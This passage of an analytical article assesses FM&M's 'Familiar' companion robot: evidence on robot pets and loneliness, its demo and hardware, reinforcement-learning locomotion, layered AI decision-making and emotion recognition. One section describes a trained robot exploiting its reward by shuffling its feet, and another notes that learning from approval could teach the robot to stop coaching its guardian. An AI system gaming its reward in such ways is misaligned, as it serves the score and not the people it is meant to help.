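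Studies of robot pets at home often have similar weaknesses. *Robotic Pet Use Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* describes a project that gave lonely older people battery-powered pets made by Joy for All. The project's partners were the manufacturer, the older people's organization AARP and the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Lovot, a huggable Japanese robot on wheels, is more like the Familiar than most robot pets are. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) reports that 15 single older adults became less lonely after repeated sessions with a Lovot, but that study had no control group either.

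The same scoping review covers a better-designed study of 60 older people living alone, who either had an AI care robot for two months or joined a control group. Those with the robot improved more on loneliness, depression and social isolation. This is some of the best evidence that a robot can help people who live alone, but the novelty of Karotz, the robot rabbit, also lasted about two months, so the improvement may have been partly a novelty effect.

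Longer studies are rare and very small. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026) followed five women aged 85 to 90, with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, who lived with a talking robot. They enjoyed talking to it, and four of the five wanted to keep it, but their scores on psychological scales did not consistently improve.

People can also approve of a robot they would not use much. In one survey covered by *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, 62% of people with dementia found the robots they tried useful, but only 29% said they would use one if they owned it. In another, 80% of people with dementia used their robot pet, while 35% of carers had to remind them to. Care-home trials mostly avoid this problem because a staff member or researcher brings the robot at a fixed time. The Familiar is supposed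 to start interactions itself, which might help, but its guardian can still switch it off.

This evidence is of little use for predicting how a robot pet would affect healthy working-age adults or families, who usually have more people to talk to than care-home residents do and more things competing for their attention. People who aren't lonely to begin with also have little room to become less lonely. The care-home results give FM&M a reason to test the Familiar with lonely older people who live alone, but they cannot support a general claim that it makes people less lonely.

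### Angle's "plate of glass" test

Angle's test for whether a companion needs a body is to imagine a plate of glass between the person and the device. If the glass changes nothing, a screen would do, and there is no reason to build a robot. A talking speaker would work nearly as well behind glass, but someone who wants to stroke a furry robot would lose a lot.

Angle's test is a good way to identify robots that are really tablets with motors, but it doesn't separate touch from physical presence. Glass prevents touch but leaves the robot in the room, where it can approach, turn towards someone or wait by the door, while a screen removes its presence too. A robot that nobody ever touched could therefore fail the test and still be better than a screen.

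Experiments support the idea that a robot's physical presence matters. In a 2011 study by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues, people moved books at the request of a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video screen. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it either way, but when it was in the room they gave it more personal space and were more likely to comply with a strange request to throw books away. Jamy Li's 2015 survey of 33 experiments also found that robots tended to be more persuasive and make a better impression when they were physically present. These findings support FM&M's idea that the Familiar could persuade someone to put down their phone. But these were mostly short experiments about persuasion and first impressions, so they do not show that a physical robot makes people less lonely over months.

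The evidence on loneliness itself is indirect and inconsistent. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (2026) suggests that physical robots may help somewhat more than conversational software alone. *Digital bridges to social connection* found an effect for robot pets but not for conversational robots. Since both have bodies, this is better evidence on how pets compare with talking robots than on how robots compare with screens. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found almost no difference between robot pets and voice assistants, but their estimate was so imprecise that either could have been much better.

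Angle's claim of a "physiological response" also has a little support. During the Auckland trial, residents' blood pressure was lower after ten minutes of stroking Paro than before. The researchers did not compare this with ten minutes of stroking a cushion or sitting quietly, either of which might have had the same effect.

That missing comparison points to the main difficulty with the glass test, which is that a plush toy passes it easily, since a toy behind glass is almost useless. If touch were the whole explanation, FM&M could sell a stuffed toy instead of a robot. Angle's case depends on touch and intelligent behavior together achieving something that neither achieves alone. Moyle and colleagues' trial gives only modest support for that, because the robotics made people look and talk more than the toy did but didn't clearly make them happier.

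### Do robot pets bring people together?

Renfrew told BBC Science Focus that his measure of success is whether guardians end up more connected to their lives. For many lonely people, that would mean seeing more of other people. Care-home studies suggest that a robot pet can give residents something to talk about, though a stuffed animal can too. At a home in Auckland, more residents joined in conversations about Paro than about the home's dog, and they talked about the robot more often. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes a study of 30 people in an elderly residence, most with mild or moderate dementia, who spent time with either Paro or a stuffed lion. They talked more to Paro than to the lion, but interaction with staff increased in both groups.

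The gains in "social interaction" that some reviews report can be misleading. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* (2025) summarizes one analysis that found an improvement of 0.49 in people with dementia. The researchers measured social interaction by watching for facial, physical and verbal engagement, so a resident who smiled at a robot and stroked it could score well without speaking to anybody.

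Banks and Banks (2005) found that visits from a living dog reduced loneliness more when residents had the dog to themselves than when they shared it in a group. The researchers concluded that the benefit did not come mainly from socializing. If robot pets work in a similar way, a Familiar could make someone feel less lonely without changing their social life.

None of these studies shows that owning a robot pet led people to spend more time with friends or family. A robot can start a conversation in a care home because other people are already in the room, but someone who lives alone has to go out or invite somebody over. The closest evidence comes from the two-month study of 60 people, in which social isolation decreased. In interviews, however, participants attributed their improvement to the robot's presence, its emotional companionship, a restored routine and greater confidence, not to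 more visits or outings.

### A trial that could answer the question for the Familiar

The most informative trial would recruit lonely adults who live alone and randomly assign them to four groups. One would get a working Familiar. Another would get a Familiar with the same body and fur that moved on a fixed script, without responding to its guardian's habits or mood. A third would get the same character on a tablet, and the fourth would get a Familiar only after the trial ended. Comparing the working robot with the scripted one would show what the AI adds, just as the disabled Paro showed what its robotics added. Comparing it with the tablet would test Angle's claim about screens.

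Such a trial would need to be large. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is about 16 divided by the square of the effect size. An effect of 0.3 would require nearly 180 people per group, or more than 700 altogether, before allowing for dropouts. An effect of 0.59, as in Mehrabi and Ghezelbash's review, would require about 46 per group. But the difference in effect between a working Familiar and a scripted one would probably be much smaller than that between having a robot and having nothing.

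The trial should last at least a year to give any novelty effect time to fade. Researchers would measure loneliness at the start and at regular intervals, and keep following people who stopped using the robot. They would also count calls, visits and outings, ideally from phone records and short diaries, since people are poor at remembering such things months later. FM&M could pay for the work, but independent researchers should run it and publish in advance their plan and a commitment to report the results, whatever they are.

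When the robot goes on sale, FM&M could start with a cheaper trial by asking early buyers to agree that half of them, chosen at random, would wait a few months for delivery, and then comparing the two halves. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (2026) describes a similar design, which researchers in Tokyo used for BOCCO emo, a small talking robot. They assigned 36 lonely older people to start a four-week program immediately and 37 to start later. Human operators helped run the robot's conversations, so its users also had some contact with people. FM&M would have to rule out that kind of help, or at least record it.

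A delayed-delivery trial would give FM&M its first controlled evidence on loneliness, and could also show whether guardians spent more or less time with other people. If their loneliness scores improved but they visited friends less, the Familiar would be doing what Angle promises while failing the test Renfrew has set. The trial could not separate the effects of the AI from those of the fur, and people who have paid for a robot may feel worse because they are waiting for it.

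## The prototype shown in May 2026

Angle brought two prototypes of the Familiar, Winston and Daphne, to New York on 4 May 2026. They walked, reacted to people and purred in front of the conference audience. The robots were only partly autonomous, and FM&M has not said how much of their behavior operators controlled. Associated Press' *Roomba pioneer aims to crack the household market again* (2026) mentions only one robot at the event, but the Associated Press photographs show both.

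Operator control can range from steering every step to pressing a button that starts a gesture. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (Grandia, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement between the two, which Disney uses for a two-legged robot. A puppeteer uses two joysticks to set where the robot looks and how fast it walks, and presses buttons for short performances such as a nod. Software on the robot keeps it balanced. Audiences often failed to notice the puppeteer, and bystanders asked "can the robot really see me?"

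If FM&M's operators worked in a similar way, the audience in New York saw good evidence that the Familiar's body can walk and gesture, but very little evidence that its AI can choose when to do so. Angle told TechRadar that he wanted to go beyond Disney's animatronics with a machine that was "not man in the loop, but actually autonomous", but that describes the product FM&M hopes to sell rather than the demonstration.

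Angle had also shown journalists a promotional video. In it, a Familiar looks around a wall at an elderly mother and her adult daughter, blinks, wiggles its ears and walks over to them. One of the women strokes it. In another scene, it pats a man with its paw to get his attention. Angle said the robots were real and that "none of this is CGI". That would rule out animation, but an operator could have controlled the robots off camera, and an editor could have cut failed attempts. In Koetsier's transcript, the narrator says that "over years, the relationship deepens", although FM&M was only about two years old.

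Other abilities are promises about the product. Fox News writes that a Familiar may tilt its head when someone smiles, nuzzle a person who seems stressed and wiggle its tail when someone is excited. These movements are easy to stage, but choosing the right moment for them is hard, and an operator could do that for the robot. Renfrew told BBC Science Focus that it will notice when someone has been "settled and disengaged for a long time", but a short conference appearance could not test that. Engadget's *One of iRobot's co-founders is now making weird little robot companions* called the first Familiar a working prototype and a proof of concept, which seems fair.

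### The body

Reports of the Familiar's size differ. Crowe compares it to a small dog, the Associated Press to a bulldog, and TechRadar to a collie or a smaller golden retriever. FM&M has not disclosed the robot's weight, though TechRadar expects it to be lighter than a dog of the same size. Weight matters because Angle says the robot will sometimes try to get its guardian to pick it up, and he hopes to sell it to retired people. Disney's two-legged robot is only 66 centimetres tall but weighs 15.4 kilograms, which many older people would struggle to lift.

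FM&M has not published a breakdown of the robot's 23 degrees of freedom. Four-legged robots usually have three in each leg, which would leave 11 for everything else. Angle told IEEE Spectrum that the Familiar expresses itself with its tail, ears, blinking eyes and a brow that can look happy, sad, angry or annoyed. If its legs have the usual three each, FM&M has used almost half of the robot's degrees of freedom for expression. Disney made a similar choice with its robot version of Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*. In *Olaf*, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) list 25 degrees of freedom, with 12 in the legs and the rest in the shoulders, neck and face.

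An actuator moves each joint. Angle showed TechRadar a 3D-printed one that was among the first things FM&M made. It includes a gearbox, which reduces the motor's speed to increase its turning force, and an encoder, which measures how far the joint has turned. He said FM&M could manufacture the actuator at a price that "would allow this Familiar to exist", and that the actuator determined the scale of the whole robot.

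A small increase in a robot's size can rule out a cheap motor. Doubling its length, width and height would make it about eight times as heavy and its legs twice as long, so its joints would need roughly 16 times the turning force to hold it up.

The prototype has a touch-sensitive coat of white and tan fur, and FM&M plans other colors. The company makes the coat by 3D knitting, a technique it took from the shoe industry. This lets designers specify the fabric's shape, vary how plush it is from place to place, and leave areas where air can get in to cool the electronics.

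Cooling is a serious problem for a robot in a costume. Olaf has a heavy head on a slim neck, and in one test a neck motor reached 100°C within 40 seconds. The team stopped the test to avoid damaging the motor. The Familiar has different proportions, but it also has to shed heat through fur, and FM&M wants people to hug it.

The robot has stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two slightly different views, and rangefinders, which measure it directly. It also has a microphone array and software that turns speech into text. An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a compact computer for robots, runs the AI. Orin modules vary widely in speed and price, and Angle did not tell TechRadar which one FM&M uses.

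The Familiar's paws can pat someone but cannot grip, so it can't fetch a dropped pair of glasses. The Verge reported that it cannot climb stairs. It can go for a walk outdoors, but its guardian should keep it out of the rain. FM&M has not disclosed its battery life. Angle says only that it can manage a walk, has a "substantial duty cycle during the day" and will charge itself when needed. Disney's two-legged robot runs for at least an hour on a battery. If the Familiar's battery lasted an hour, that would be enough for most walks, but the robot would spend much of the day charging.

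### How a robot with cheap joints learns to walk

Morgan Pope, FM&M's creative director, has said that Disney's two-legged robots helped persuade him the Familiar was feasible, because they walked well without perfect motors. Cheap joints don't move exactly as the software specifies. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) explains that small, weak motors need high gear ratios, which add friction and backlash, the slack between gear teeth that lets the motor turn slightly before the leg moves. These joints also tend to lack sensors that measure turning force, which makes them harder to simulate accurately.

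Reinforcement learning deals with these faults by including them in the robot's practice. Grandia and colleagues started with walks that artists had animated. In simulation, a neural network controlled a copy of the robot and earned points at each moment for matching the animation. One part of the score was exp(−200*d*²), where *d* is the horizontal distance in metres between the robot's torso and its target. A torso exactly on target earned one point, one 5 centimetres off earned about 0.6, and one 10 centimetres off about 0.14. The network also earned points for staying upright and lost points for jerky movements. An attempt ended if the robot's head or torso touched the ground.

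The team also had to make the simulated joints behave like real ones. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Compliant Bipedal Locomotion on Torque Sensor-Less Gear-Driven Humanoid* (2022) describes the gap between simulation and reality as especially critical in a legged robot's actuators. Disney's engineers therefore tested individual actuators, built a mathematical model of each type, and varied its properties within the range they had measured. They also varied the robot's mass, the friction and the ground, and gave the robot random pushes.

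A network trained on many slightly different robots, instead of one perfect robot whose joints always end up exactly where they should, has to learn to correct errors as they happen. Engineers then load the trained network onto the real robot, where it reads the joint positions and the tilt of the body and sends out new joint targets 50 times a second. Disney's robots ran for about 10 hours in public without a fall.

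This kind of training no longer needs a huge computer. Müller and colleagues trained Olaf in about two days on one high-end gaming graphics card, which simulated 8,192 robots at once. Angle told Koetsier that reinforcement learning had replaced "complex manual modeling" of movement. He seems to have overstated this, because Disney's engineers still modeled their motors carefully, though they no longer had to work out by hand how the robot should recover from every stumble.

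Disney's results support only part of Pope's argument. The legs of Disney's robot use off-the-shelf actuators with low gear ratios, known as quasi-direct drive, which reduce friction and backlash. Only the small motors in its head have high gear ratios. Disney has shown that a robot can walk well on standard parts, but not that it can do so on the cheapest ones. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning on the ROBOTIS-OP3, a low-cost humanoid with highly geared joints, but it is a miniature robot and puts much less load on its legs. FM&M has not disclosed its actuator's gear ratio, so we can't tell which of the two robots the Familiar more closely resembles in this respect. The Familiar's four legs do make balancing easier.

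The Familiar also has to be faster than Disney's two-legged robot. IEEE Spectrum reports that the Familiar can keep up with a person at normal walking pace, which is about twice the Disney robot's top speed of 0.7 metres per second.

Reinforcement learning can help with heat and noise too. To protect Olaf's neck, Müller and colleagues penalized the network whenever a motor's temperature *T* rose faster than γ(80 − *T*), where γ is a positive constant. The permitted rate of heating falls as the motor warms up and reaches zero at 80°C. The network learned to relax the robot's pose slightly when the motor got hot, and after Olaf had run for an hour, the motor was at about 77°C. A similar penalty for heavy footfalls cut the average noise by 13.5 decibels, which most people would hear as less than half as loud. Both methods would suit a furry robot in a living room, though FM&M has not said whether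 it uses them.

The weakness of the method is that a robot learns what its designers reward, which may not be quite what they want. When Grandia and colleagues rewarded their robot for moving at the right speed but not for matching the animated leg movements, it shuffled its feet rapidly. Taylor describes a robot at the World Humanoid Robot Games in China that beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record and then ran at full speed into a padded wall because nobody had programmed it to stop. A Familiar will need practice at everyday things such as stopping short of a crawling baby, and a smooth walk across a stage is little evidence that it can do them.

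### The case for an "abstract bear"

Angle told the Associated Press that FM&M avoided the shape of a human, dog or cat "to steer away from all of those preconceptions". In TechFirst's *Just maybe, the robot you actually want isn't a humanoid*, he says that people know dogs can climb stairs, so a robot dog that can't will seem defective, but nobody knows whether an abstract bear can climb them.

This is a good argument against making the Familiar humanoid, since a machine whose hands can't pick anything up would look broken. It is less convincing as an argument against making it a dog, because people compared the Familiar to one anyway. TechRadar called it "dog-like" and compared its triangular face to a cat's. TechFirst opens by calling it a "robot dog" and corrects this a few lines later. FM&M encourages the comparison by making a robot that stretches in greeting, wiggles its tail and goes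 for walks.

The Disney robot gives another reason to doubt Angle's reasoning that people will expect little of a robot that doesn't look like a familiar animal. It doesn't resemble one, yet bystanders often assumed it could see them, and some asked how it knew what they were saying. These remarks were made at public events, not in an experiment, but they suggest that lifelike movement could raise people's expectations of a robot even when its shape is unfamiliar.

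Maja Matarić, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who advises FM&M, got down on the floor and hugged the prototype when she first saw it. She told the Associated Press that decades of research had shown that people find a robot more appealing and lovable when it is "cute, personalized and vulnerable." Her claim supports the big eyes and bear-cub ears, but it doesn't cover what people expect of the robot. Affection might make guardians more forgiving when the robot fails, but it might also lead them to believe that the robot understands more than it does.

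The history of robot pets doesn't settle whether an unfamiliar animal is the better choice. IEEE Spectrum cites Paro, the robot seal, and Pleo, the robot dinosaur, as successful examples of choosing an animal that people don't know firsthand. Paro has lasted, but Pleo's maker went bankrupt less than two years after releasing it. Sony's Aibo was plainly a dog, yet Crowe counts it among the few companion robots that got beyond novelty.

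FM&M could test Angle's idea fairly cheaply, because it can knit a coat in almost any shape. It could show some people a Familiar that looks like a dog and others the abstract bear, with identical behavior, and ask what they expect each to do. Asking again after a month at home would be more useful, because an unfamiliar shape may prevent disappointment on the first day but may not once the guardian has discovered the robot's limits, such as with stairs.

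### Physical safety

A robot that walks around a home can fall on someone. Pope told IEEE Spectrum that the Familiar's low center of gravity helps, and that if it loses power it "collapses downward safely rather than tipping over". Soft rubber, padding and fur cover the body, so a leg should not hit anyone with much force. Disney took a similar approach with its Olaf robot, whose foam body absorbs some of the impact when it falls. Magnets hold Olaf's arms and nose in place, so they come off instead of breaking.

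These precautions make sense on a level floor, but a robot that suddenly goes limp at the top of a staircase could still tumble down. One reader asked about this under Crowe's article and pointed out that Roombas could avoid stairs. The Familiar's rangefinders could in principle detect a drop, but FM&M has not said how reliably the robot avoids one, which matters more because it can't climb stairs.

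People can also trip over the Familiar, and padding won't prevent that. FM&M wants it to follow its guardian into the kitchen and wait by the door, where someone carrying a pan or a bag of shopping may not see it. People trip over dogs too, but a dog will usually get out of the way. For older guardians, a fall over the robot could be much more serious than a knock from one of its legs. FM&M should test how well the robot stays out of people's way, especially in the dark.

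FM&M also plans to use the robot's expressions as warnings. If someone carries it somewhere high or puts it near an open flame, Pope said, it can "act visibly scared". Most people would understand that more quickly than a beep or a flashing light, and it suits a robot that doesn't speak. But the warning works only if the software recognizes the danger and someone sees it. If the Familiar approaches a lit fireplace in an empty room, it will have to back away by itself.

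## How the Familiar decides what to do

Several layers of software determine whether a Familiar backs away from a fireplace, nuzzles its guardian or stays where it is. FM&M has not published a technical description of them, but Angle outlined the system to Koetsier and to IEEE Spectrum, and the two accounts are fairly consistent.

1. The robot's sensors and speech-to-text software produce what Angle calls a "tableau", roughly a snapshot of what is happening and what people have just said.
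2. A small multimodal model combines the tableau with the robot's personality, emotional state and memories. It then generates a general decision, such as trying to cheer someone up.
3. A behavior engine turns that decision into goals and actions using behavior trees, branching plans that video games have long used for their characters. One might tell the robot to walk over to a person, go to the door if they look up, and pat their leg if they don't. The system updates its goals about once a second.
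4. A fast motion model, which FM&M trained by reinforcement learning, moves the joints.

Other accounts divide the work differently. Crowe writes that the multimodal model interprets faces, gestures and tone of voice, and that FM&M trained the behavior engine on stories to choose a response. Angle told both IEEE Spectrum and Business Insider that the stories trained the model itself, so his version is probably right. He also implied to Business Insider that other software recognizes faces and emotional states before the model is used.

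If earlier software reduces a tearful face to the word "sad", the model can't go back to the image and correct the mistake when the guardian is only chopping onions. Speech-to-text has a similar weakness, since "I'm fine" looks the same in writing however someone says it. According to Fox News, FM&M says the robot also reads tone of voice, so some part of the system presumably analyzes sound as well as words.

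### Slow decisions and fast movements

The layers run at different speeds because a walking robot has to correct its movements faster than a multimodal model can respond. A decision about whether someone wants company can wait a second, but at a normal walking pace a Familiar would cover about 1.4 metres between updates of its goals. If it stepped on a toy just after one update, it could fall before the next. With a motion model that corrected the joints 50 times a second, as Disney's does, it would travel less than 3 centimetres between corrections.

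Separate layers are also easier to replace. Angle told TechRadar that he couldn't yet say which AI models the Familiar would use, because "every month, there's a best model". As long as a new model produces the same kind of decision, FM&M can install it without retraining the robot to walk.

Frequent updates could make the robot switch back and forth between comforting its guardian and leading them to the door without finishing either. The behavior engine therefore has to keep a goal until there is a good reason to drop it, but drop it immediately if someone says "stop". FM&M has not explained how the engine balances these two requirements.

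Angle also told IEEE Spectrum that nothing about the Familiar's behavior is "fully deterministic". A generative model usually chooses among several likely outputs, so the same situation can lead to different decisions. This makes the robot less repetitive but harder to test, because engineers have to run each situation many times to find rare bad decisions. The behavior engine would be a sensible place for fixed limits that override the model, such as a rule against patting a sleeping baby.

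### A model trained on stories

FM&M hired Hollywood scriptwriters to write about intelligent creatures that have a special connection with one person. Angle told Business Insider that the company then used generative AI to turn their scripts into "tens of thousands of mini stories and variations" and trained the model on those. Crowe mentions only thousands.

FM&M has not released any of the stories. A useful one would probably describe a situation and how the Familiar responds. In an invented example, a man comes home, drops his bag and doesn't say hello. His Familiar would normally bounce over, but this time it follows him quietly and lies down by his chair. Given enough variations on the people, rooms and moods, the model should respond sensibly to situations that no writer described.

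Training on stories is a reasonable way to give a robot a consistent character, and much less intrusive than filming thousands of families at home. A simpler method is to write the character into the model's instructions. *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?* (2025) describes a system in which a language model chooses nonverbal actions from a list to suit a virtual character's personality, with extroverts using broader gestures and livelier expressions. Training on stories builds the character into the model itself, so a small model doesn't need long instructions for every decision.

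A scriptwriter can write that a man is upset, but the robot has to infer this from a dim view of his face. Stories can teach a model how to respond to sadness without teaching it to recognize sadness. They are also mostly about things happening, while on most evenings the best thing a Familiar can do is lie still. Unless FM&M includes plenty of stories in which the robot lies still for hours, the model may learn to intervene too often.

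Familiar Machines & Magic calls the model "custom" and "small" but does not give its size or say what else it used for training. Nvidia's Orin computers have 4 to 64 gigabytes of memory, and a heavily compressed model needs about half a gigabyte per billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Familiar's model could therefore have anywhere from a few billion to more than 50 billion parameters, but it is probably near the lower end because the robot has to be affordable and run on a battery.

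### Memory and learning from reactions

The Familiar is supposed to change as it gets to know its guardian. Angle told Koetsier that it learns which behaviors get a positive reaction and adjusts the ones that don't. He told IEEE Spectrum that it works out its role in a household "within a few days". That is ambitious, since the robot would see a daily routine such as bedtime only a few times, and weekend bedtimes may not be typical.

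FM&M has not said how the robot stores its memories. The company could leave the model unchanged and save notes, such as "usually goes to bed at 11", for the model to read before each decision, or it could keep training the model on what happens in the home. Notes seem more likely. They are easier to check, correct and delete. Further training might capture subtler habits, but it needs more computing power and could gradually erode the character that the stories created.

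It is also unclear how well the robot adapts offline. IEEE Spectrum reports that a Familiar without internet access would lose only new features. But Angle told Business Insider that connecting the robot to the internet "lets its behavior take better advantage of what it has learned", which suggests a disconnected robot may adapt less.

More information about a guardian does not always help a small model. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) tests how well AI models judge what a robot should do on its own initiative, with and without a profile of the person involved. For one participant, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 51% without a profile, 36% when given only the person's level of trust in robots, and 55% with a full profile. A model with 27 billion parameters did slightly better with every type of profile than with none. One participant is weak evidence, but FM&M should check that its own model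 improves as the robot's memories accumulate.

Learning from approval also conflicts with the coaching that Angle promises. Someone enjoying their phone will rarely be pleased when a robot pats their leg. If the Familiar learns from immediate reactions, it will learn not to interrupt, which would make it more popular but less useful. FM&M could avoid this by letting guardians set the goals and having the robot learn only how to pursue them. The company could also give more weight to whether the guardian eventually went to bed than to whether they smiled. It has not said which reactions count.

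### A late night on the phone

Phone use is one of Angle's favorite examples. He told Business Insider that a guardian could tell the robot, "Daphne, I've been doing this too long," and it would get up and run to the door. The robot's job is harder when nobody asks for help. The details of the following case are invented to show what each layer would have to do.

It is 11:40 on a Tuesday night, and a woman is lying on her sofa looking at her phone. The robot's cameras capture her face from below, half hidden by the phone. The rangefinders place her 2 metres away, behind a coffee table. The microphones pick up a man talking in a video, and the software transcribes what he says. The robot's memory includes that she usually goes to bed at 11, that she asked last week for help to stop scrolling, and that she pushed its paw away on Sunday.

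From all this, the model makes a general decision to encourage her to go to bed. The behavior engine starts with a gentle plan, in which the robot walks around the table and sits where she can see it. If she looks up, it will head for the bedroom. If she ignores it for 20 seconds, it will pat her once, and if she pushes it away again, it will lie down and leave her alone for the night. The motion model works out the steps and corrects the robot's balance when a paw slips on the rug. She laughs and gets up, and the robot records that sitting in view worked.

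The same plan would go badly wrong if she were reading messages from her sister at a hospital. The cameras would show much the same scene, a woman lying still with a phone late at night, so the model could easily make the same decision. The other layers would carry it out perfectly, and the robot would trot cheerfully towards the bedroom when she wanted comfort or to be left alone. Better walking would not help, because the mistake would be in the model's decision.

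Mistakes can happen at other stages too. If the man in the video says "let's go outside" and the software attributes his words to her, the robot may run to the front door. It might also not know that she has Wednesday off. She can tell something is wrong when the robot bumps into the table, but when it misreads a situation, she may think it is being playful. If she laughs, the robot could learn to repeat the mistake.

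### Similar systems and their results

FM&M has not disclosed response times or success rates for the Familiar, but researchers have measured robots with similar designs. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (2026), a systematic review, reports that expressive robots often combine generative planning with rule-based execution to keep delays short. *Y-BotFrame* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged assistant that takes this approach. A language model interprets spoken instructions and sensor data, then breaks the job into tasks the robot can carry out.

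*VLingNav* (2026) gives timings for a navigation system on the Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot. The robot sends camera images to a remote server, where a model plans a path in under 300 milliseconds. Communication adds about 100 milliseconds, so the robot gets roughly 2.5 new plans a second, and a separate controller keeps it on the path between plans. The Familiar updates its goals less than half as often, which is probably often enough because moods change more slowly than routes.

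Success rates tend to fall when a robot has to interpret what it sees. *An Intelligent-Cloud Edge Multimodal Interaction System for Robots* (2026) tested TonyPi, a small humanoid. It succeeded at 95% of commands with one action, 88% of those that combined actions and 82% of tasks that depended on vision. The visual failures came mainly from misread images, communication delays and model responses in the wrong format. A set of rules between the model and the robot's movements blocked 90% of the impossible combinations tested. If FM&M relies on its behavior engine to catch the model's mistakes, some could still get through.

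*Quadrupped-Legged Robot Movement Plan Generation using Large Language Model* (Muhtadin, Vincentius and colleagues, 2025) reports an overall success rate above 90% for a four-legged robot that navigates by plain-language instructions. In both that study and the TonyPi tests, people told the robot what to do, so it was clear what counted as success. A Familiar will often act without instructions. It could walk to the right person, pat them gently and still fail because they wanted to be left alone, so these figures probably overstate how well a companion robot could do.

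Using memories can also take time. *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes JANUS, a system that looks up evidence before answering a question. JANUS took about 2.46 seconds per answer, not counting speech, network delays or the robot's movements. The Familiar doesn't have to compose a spoken answer, but it may still need to search its memories less often than it updates its goals.

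### How well AI recognizes emotions

FM&M says the Familiar can read facial expressions, tone of voice and body language, but has not published error rates. Recent tests suggest it will often be wrong.

*E³mo-Bench* (2026) separates the emotions people express from those a scene evokes in a viewer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest, at about 62% for evoked emotions and 53% for expressed ones. The Familiar needs to recognize expressed emotions, which are harder because the clues include tiny facial movements.

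Poor viewing conditions make the task harder still. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tests models on material with degraded or missing cues. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, had an F1 score of only 47 out of 100, a measure that penalizes both missed emotions and false alarms. When facial details were poor, removing the sound reduced its score from 50 to 37. The woman on the sofa poses nearly the same problem, since the phone hides part of her face and she isn't speaking.

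A talkative guardian would give the robot more information about their emotions. Researchers used *EmotionDialogCN* (2026), a collection of spontaneous conversations in Mandarin, to train separate systems to recognize emotions from words and from voices. The best result from words alone was 71%, compared with a little over 60% from voices.

Words can mislead too, as when someone says "I'm fine" in a flat voice. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) found that such conflicts made a generative model less accurate but could improve a discriminative model, which only sorts inputs into categories. This is an argument for having separate software recognize emotions first, as Angle seemed to describe to Business Insider, even though the main model then can't check the original evidence.

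Small models have done much worse than large ones. *DinoCompanion* (2025), which presents a dinosaur-shaped companion robot for children, includes a test of emotion recognition on which three open models with 1 to 2 billion parameters averaged 8% to 17%. The best of them scored 30% on basic emotions and less than 4% on complex ones. Small models have improved since then, and FM&M can train its own for this job. Larger models have improved too, but that helps the Familiar only if FM&M can fit similar abilities onto the robot's own computer.

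Even a good recognizer would raise many false alarms, because most people are not upset most of the time. Suppose a guardian is upset on five evenings out of 100. The robot detects distress on four of them, but also wrongly detects it on one in five of the other 95 evenings. It would offer comfort on 23 evenings, and the guardian would not be upset on 19 of them.

An unnecessary nuzzle does little harm, but pestering someone who has just had bad news does more. So FM&M should make the robot slow to pester people and quicker to do things that suit several moods, such as sitting nearby.

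### Why it understands speech but doesn't talk

The Familiar understands speech but makes only animal-like sounds. Angle told IEEE Spectrum that he doesn't believe AI can yet talk to people "in a safe, responsible fashion". He told Business Insider that if the robot doesn't talk, parents need not worry about it giving dating advice to a four-year-old. This may change, because he talked to Crowe about what FM&M could make "as we get responsible communication".

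Because the Familiar can't talk, it avoids some serious risks, such as telling someone the wrong dose of a medicine or arguing them into a false belief. It can still give bad advice through its actions. If it leads someone to the front door at midnight, it is suggesting that they go out, and the guardian can't ask it why.

That may also make the Familiar less persuasive. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots*, Vonschallen (2025) ran a pilot experiment in which talking robots tried to influence people's decisions. Participants responded well to expressive gestures and to polite suggestions with reasons, and they wanted arguments that took more account of their own circumstances. Although the Familiar can make expressive gestures, it can't give people reasons.

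The Familiar's lack of speech will hide some of its faults. If it told a cheerful person "you seem sad", the mistake would be obvious, but a nuzzle could mean almost anything. Vonschallen's participants noticed delayed responses, whereas a furry creature that takes two seconds to look up seems normal. This should make the Familiar more convincing, but guardians will also find it harder to tell how much the robot has understood.

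FM&M doesn't want the robot to obey every command either. IEEE Spectrum's reporter thought the robot could very likely understand everything its guardian said and do exactly as told, but that obeying every command would spoil the impression of a creature with its own aims. The systematic review of human-robot interaction lends this some support, reporting that people like being able to adjust a robot in broad ways, but that too much detailed control can make it seem less like an intelligent social agent.

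A guardian can't easily tell whether the robot has refused a request or failed to hear it. This hardly matters when someone invites the robot to play, but it does when they say "stop". FM&M should program a few commands that always work, keep them separate from the generative model and tell guardians what they are. Angle told Koetsier that the robot is "well-behaved", but FM&M has not said whether the robot has any such commands.

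### Was this impossible six months earlier?

Angle's claim varied between interviews. He told Crowe that the work "literally was impossible" six months earlier, but told Business Insider only that "some of this technology didn't exist". In the TechRadar interview, he made the claim just after praising what a small software team can do with AI programming tools.

By November 2025, six months before the unveiling, researchers had already built much of what the Familiar needs. In June, *DinoCompanion* presented a multimodal robot that responded to children's emotions. By September, other researchers had used language models to choose expressive gestures and to run persuasive social robots. Muhtadin and colleagues' four-legged robot followed in December and VLingNav in January, so work on both must have started earlier. The general design was therefore possible earlier than Angle says.

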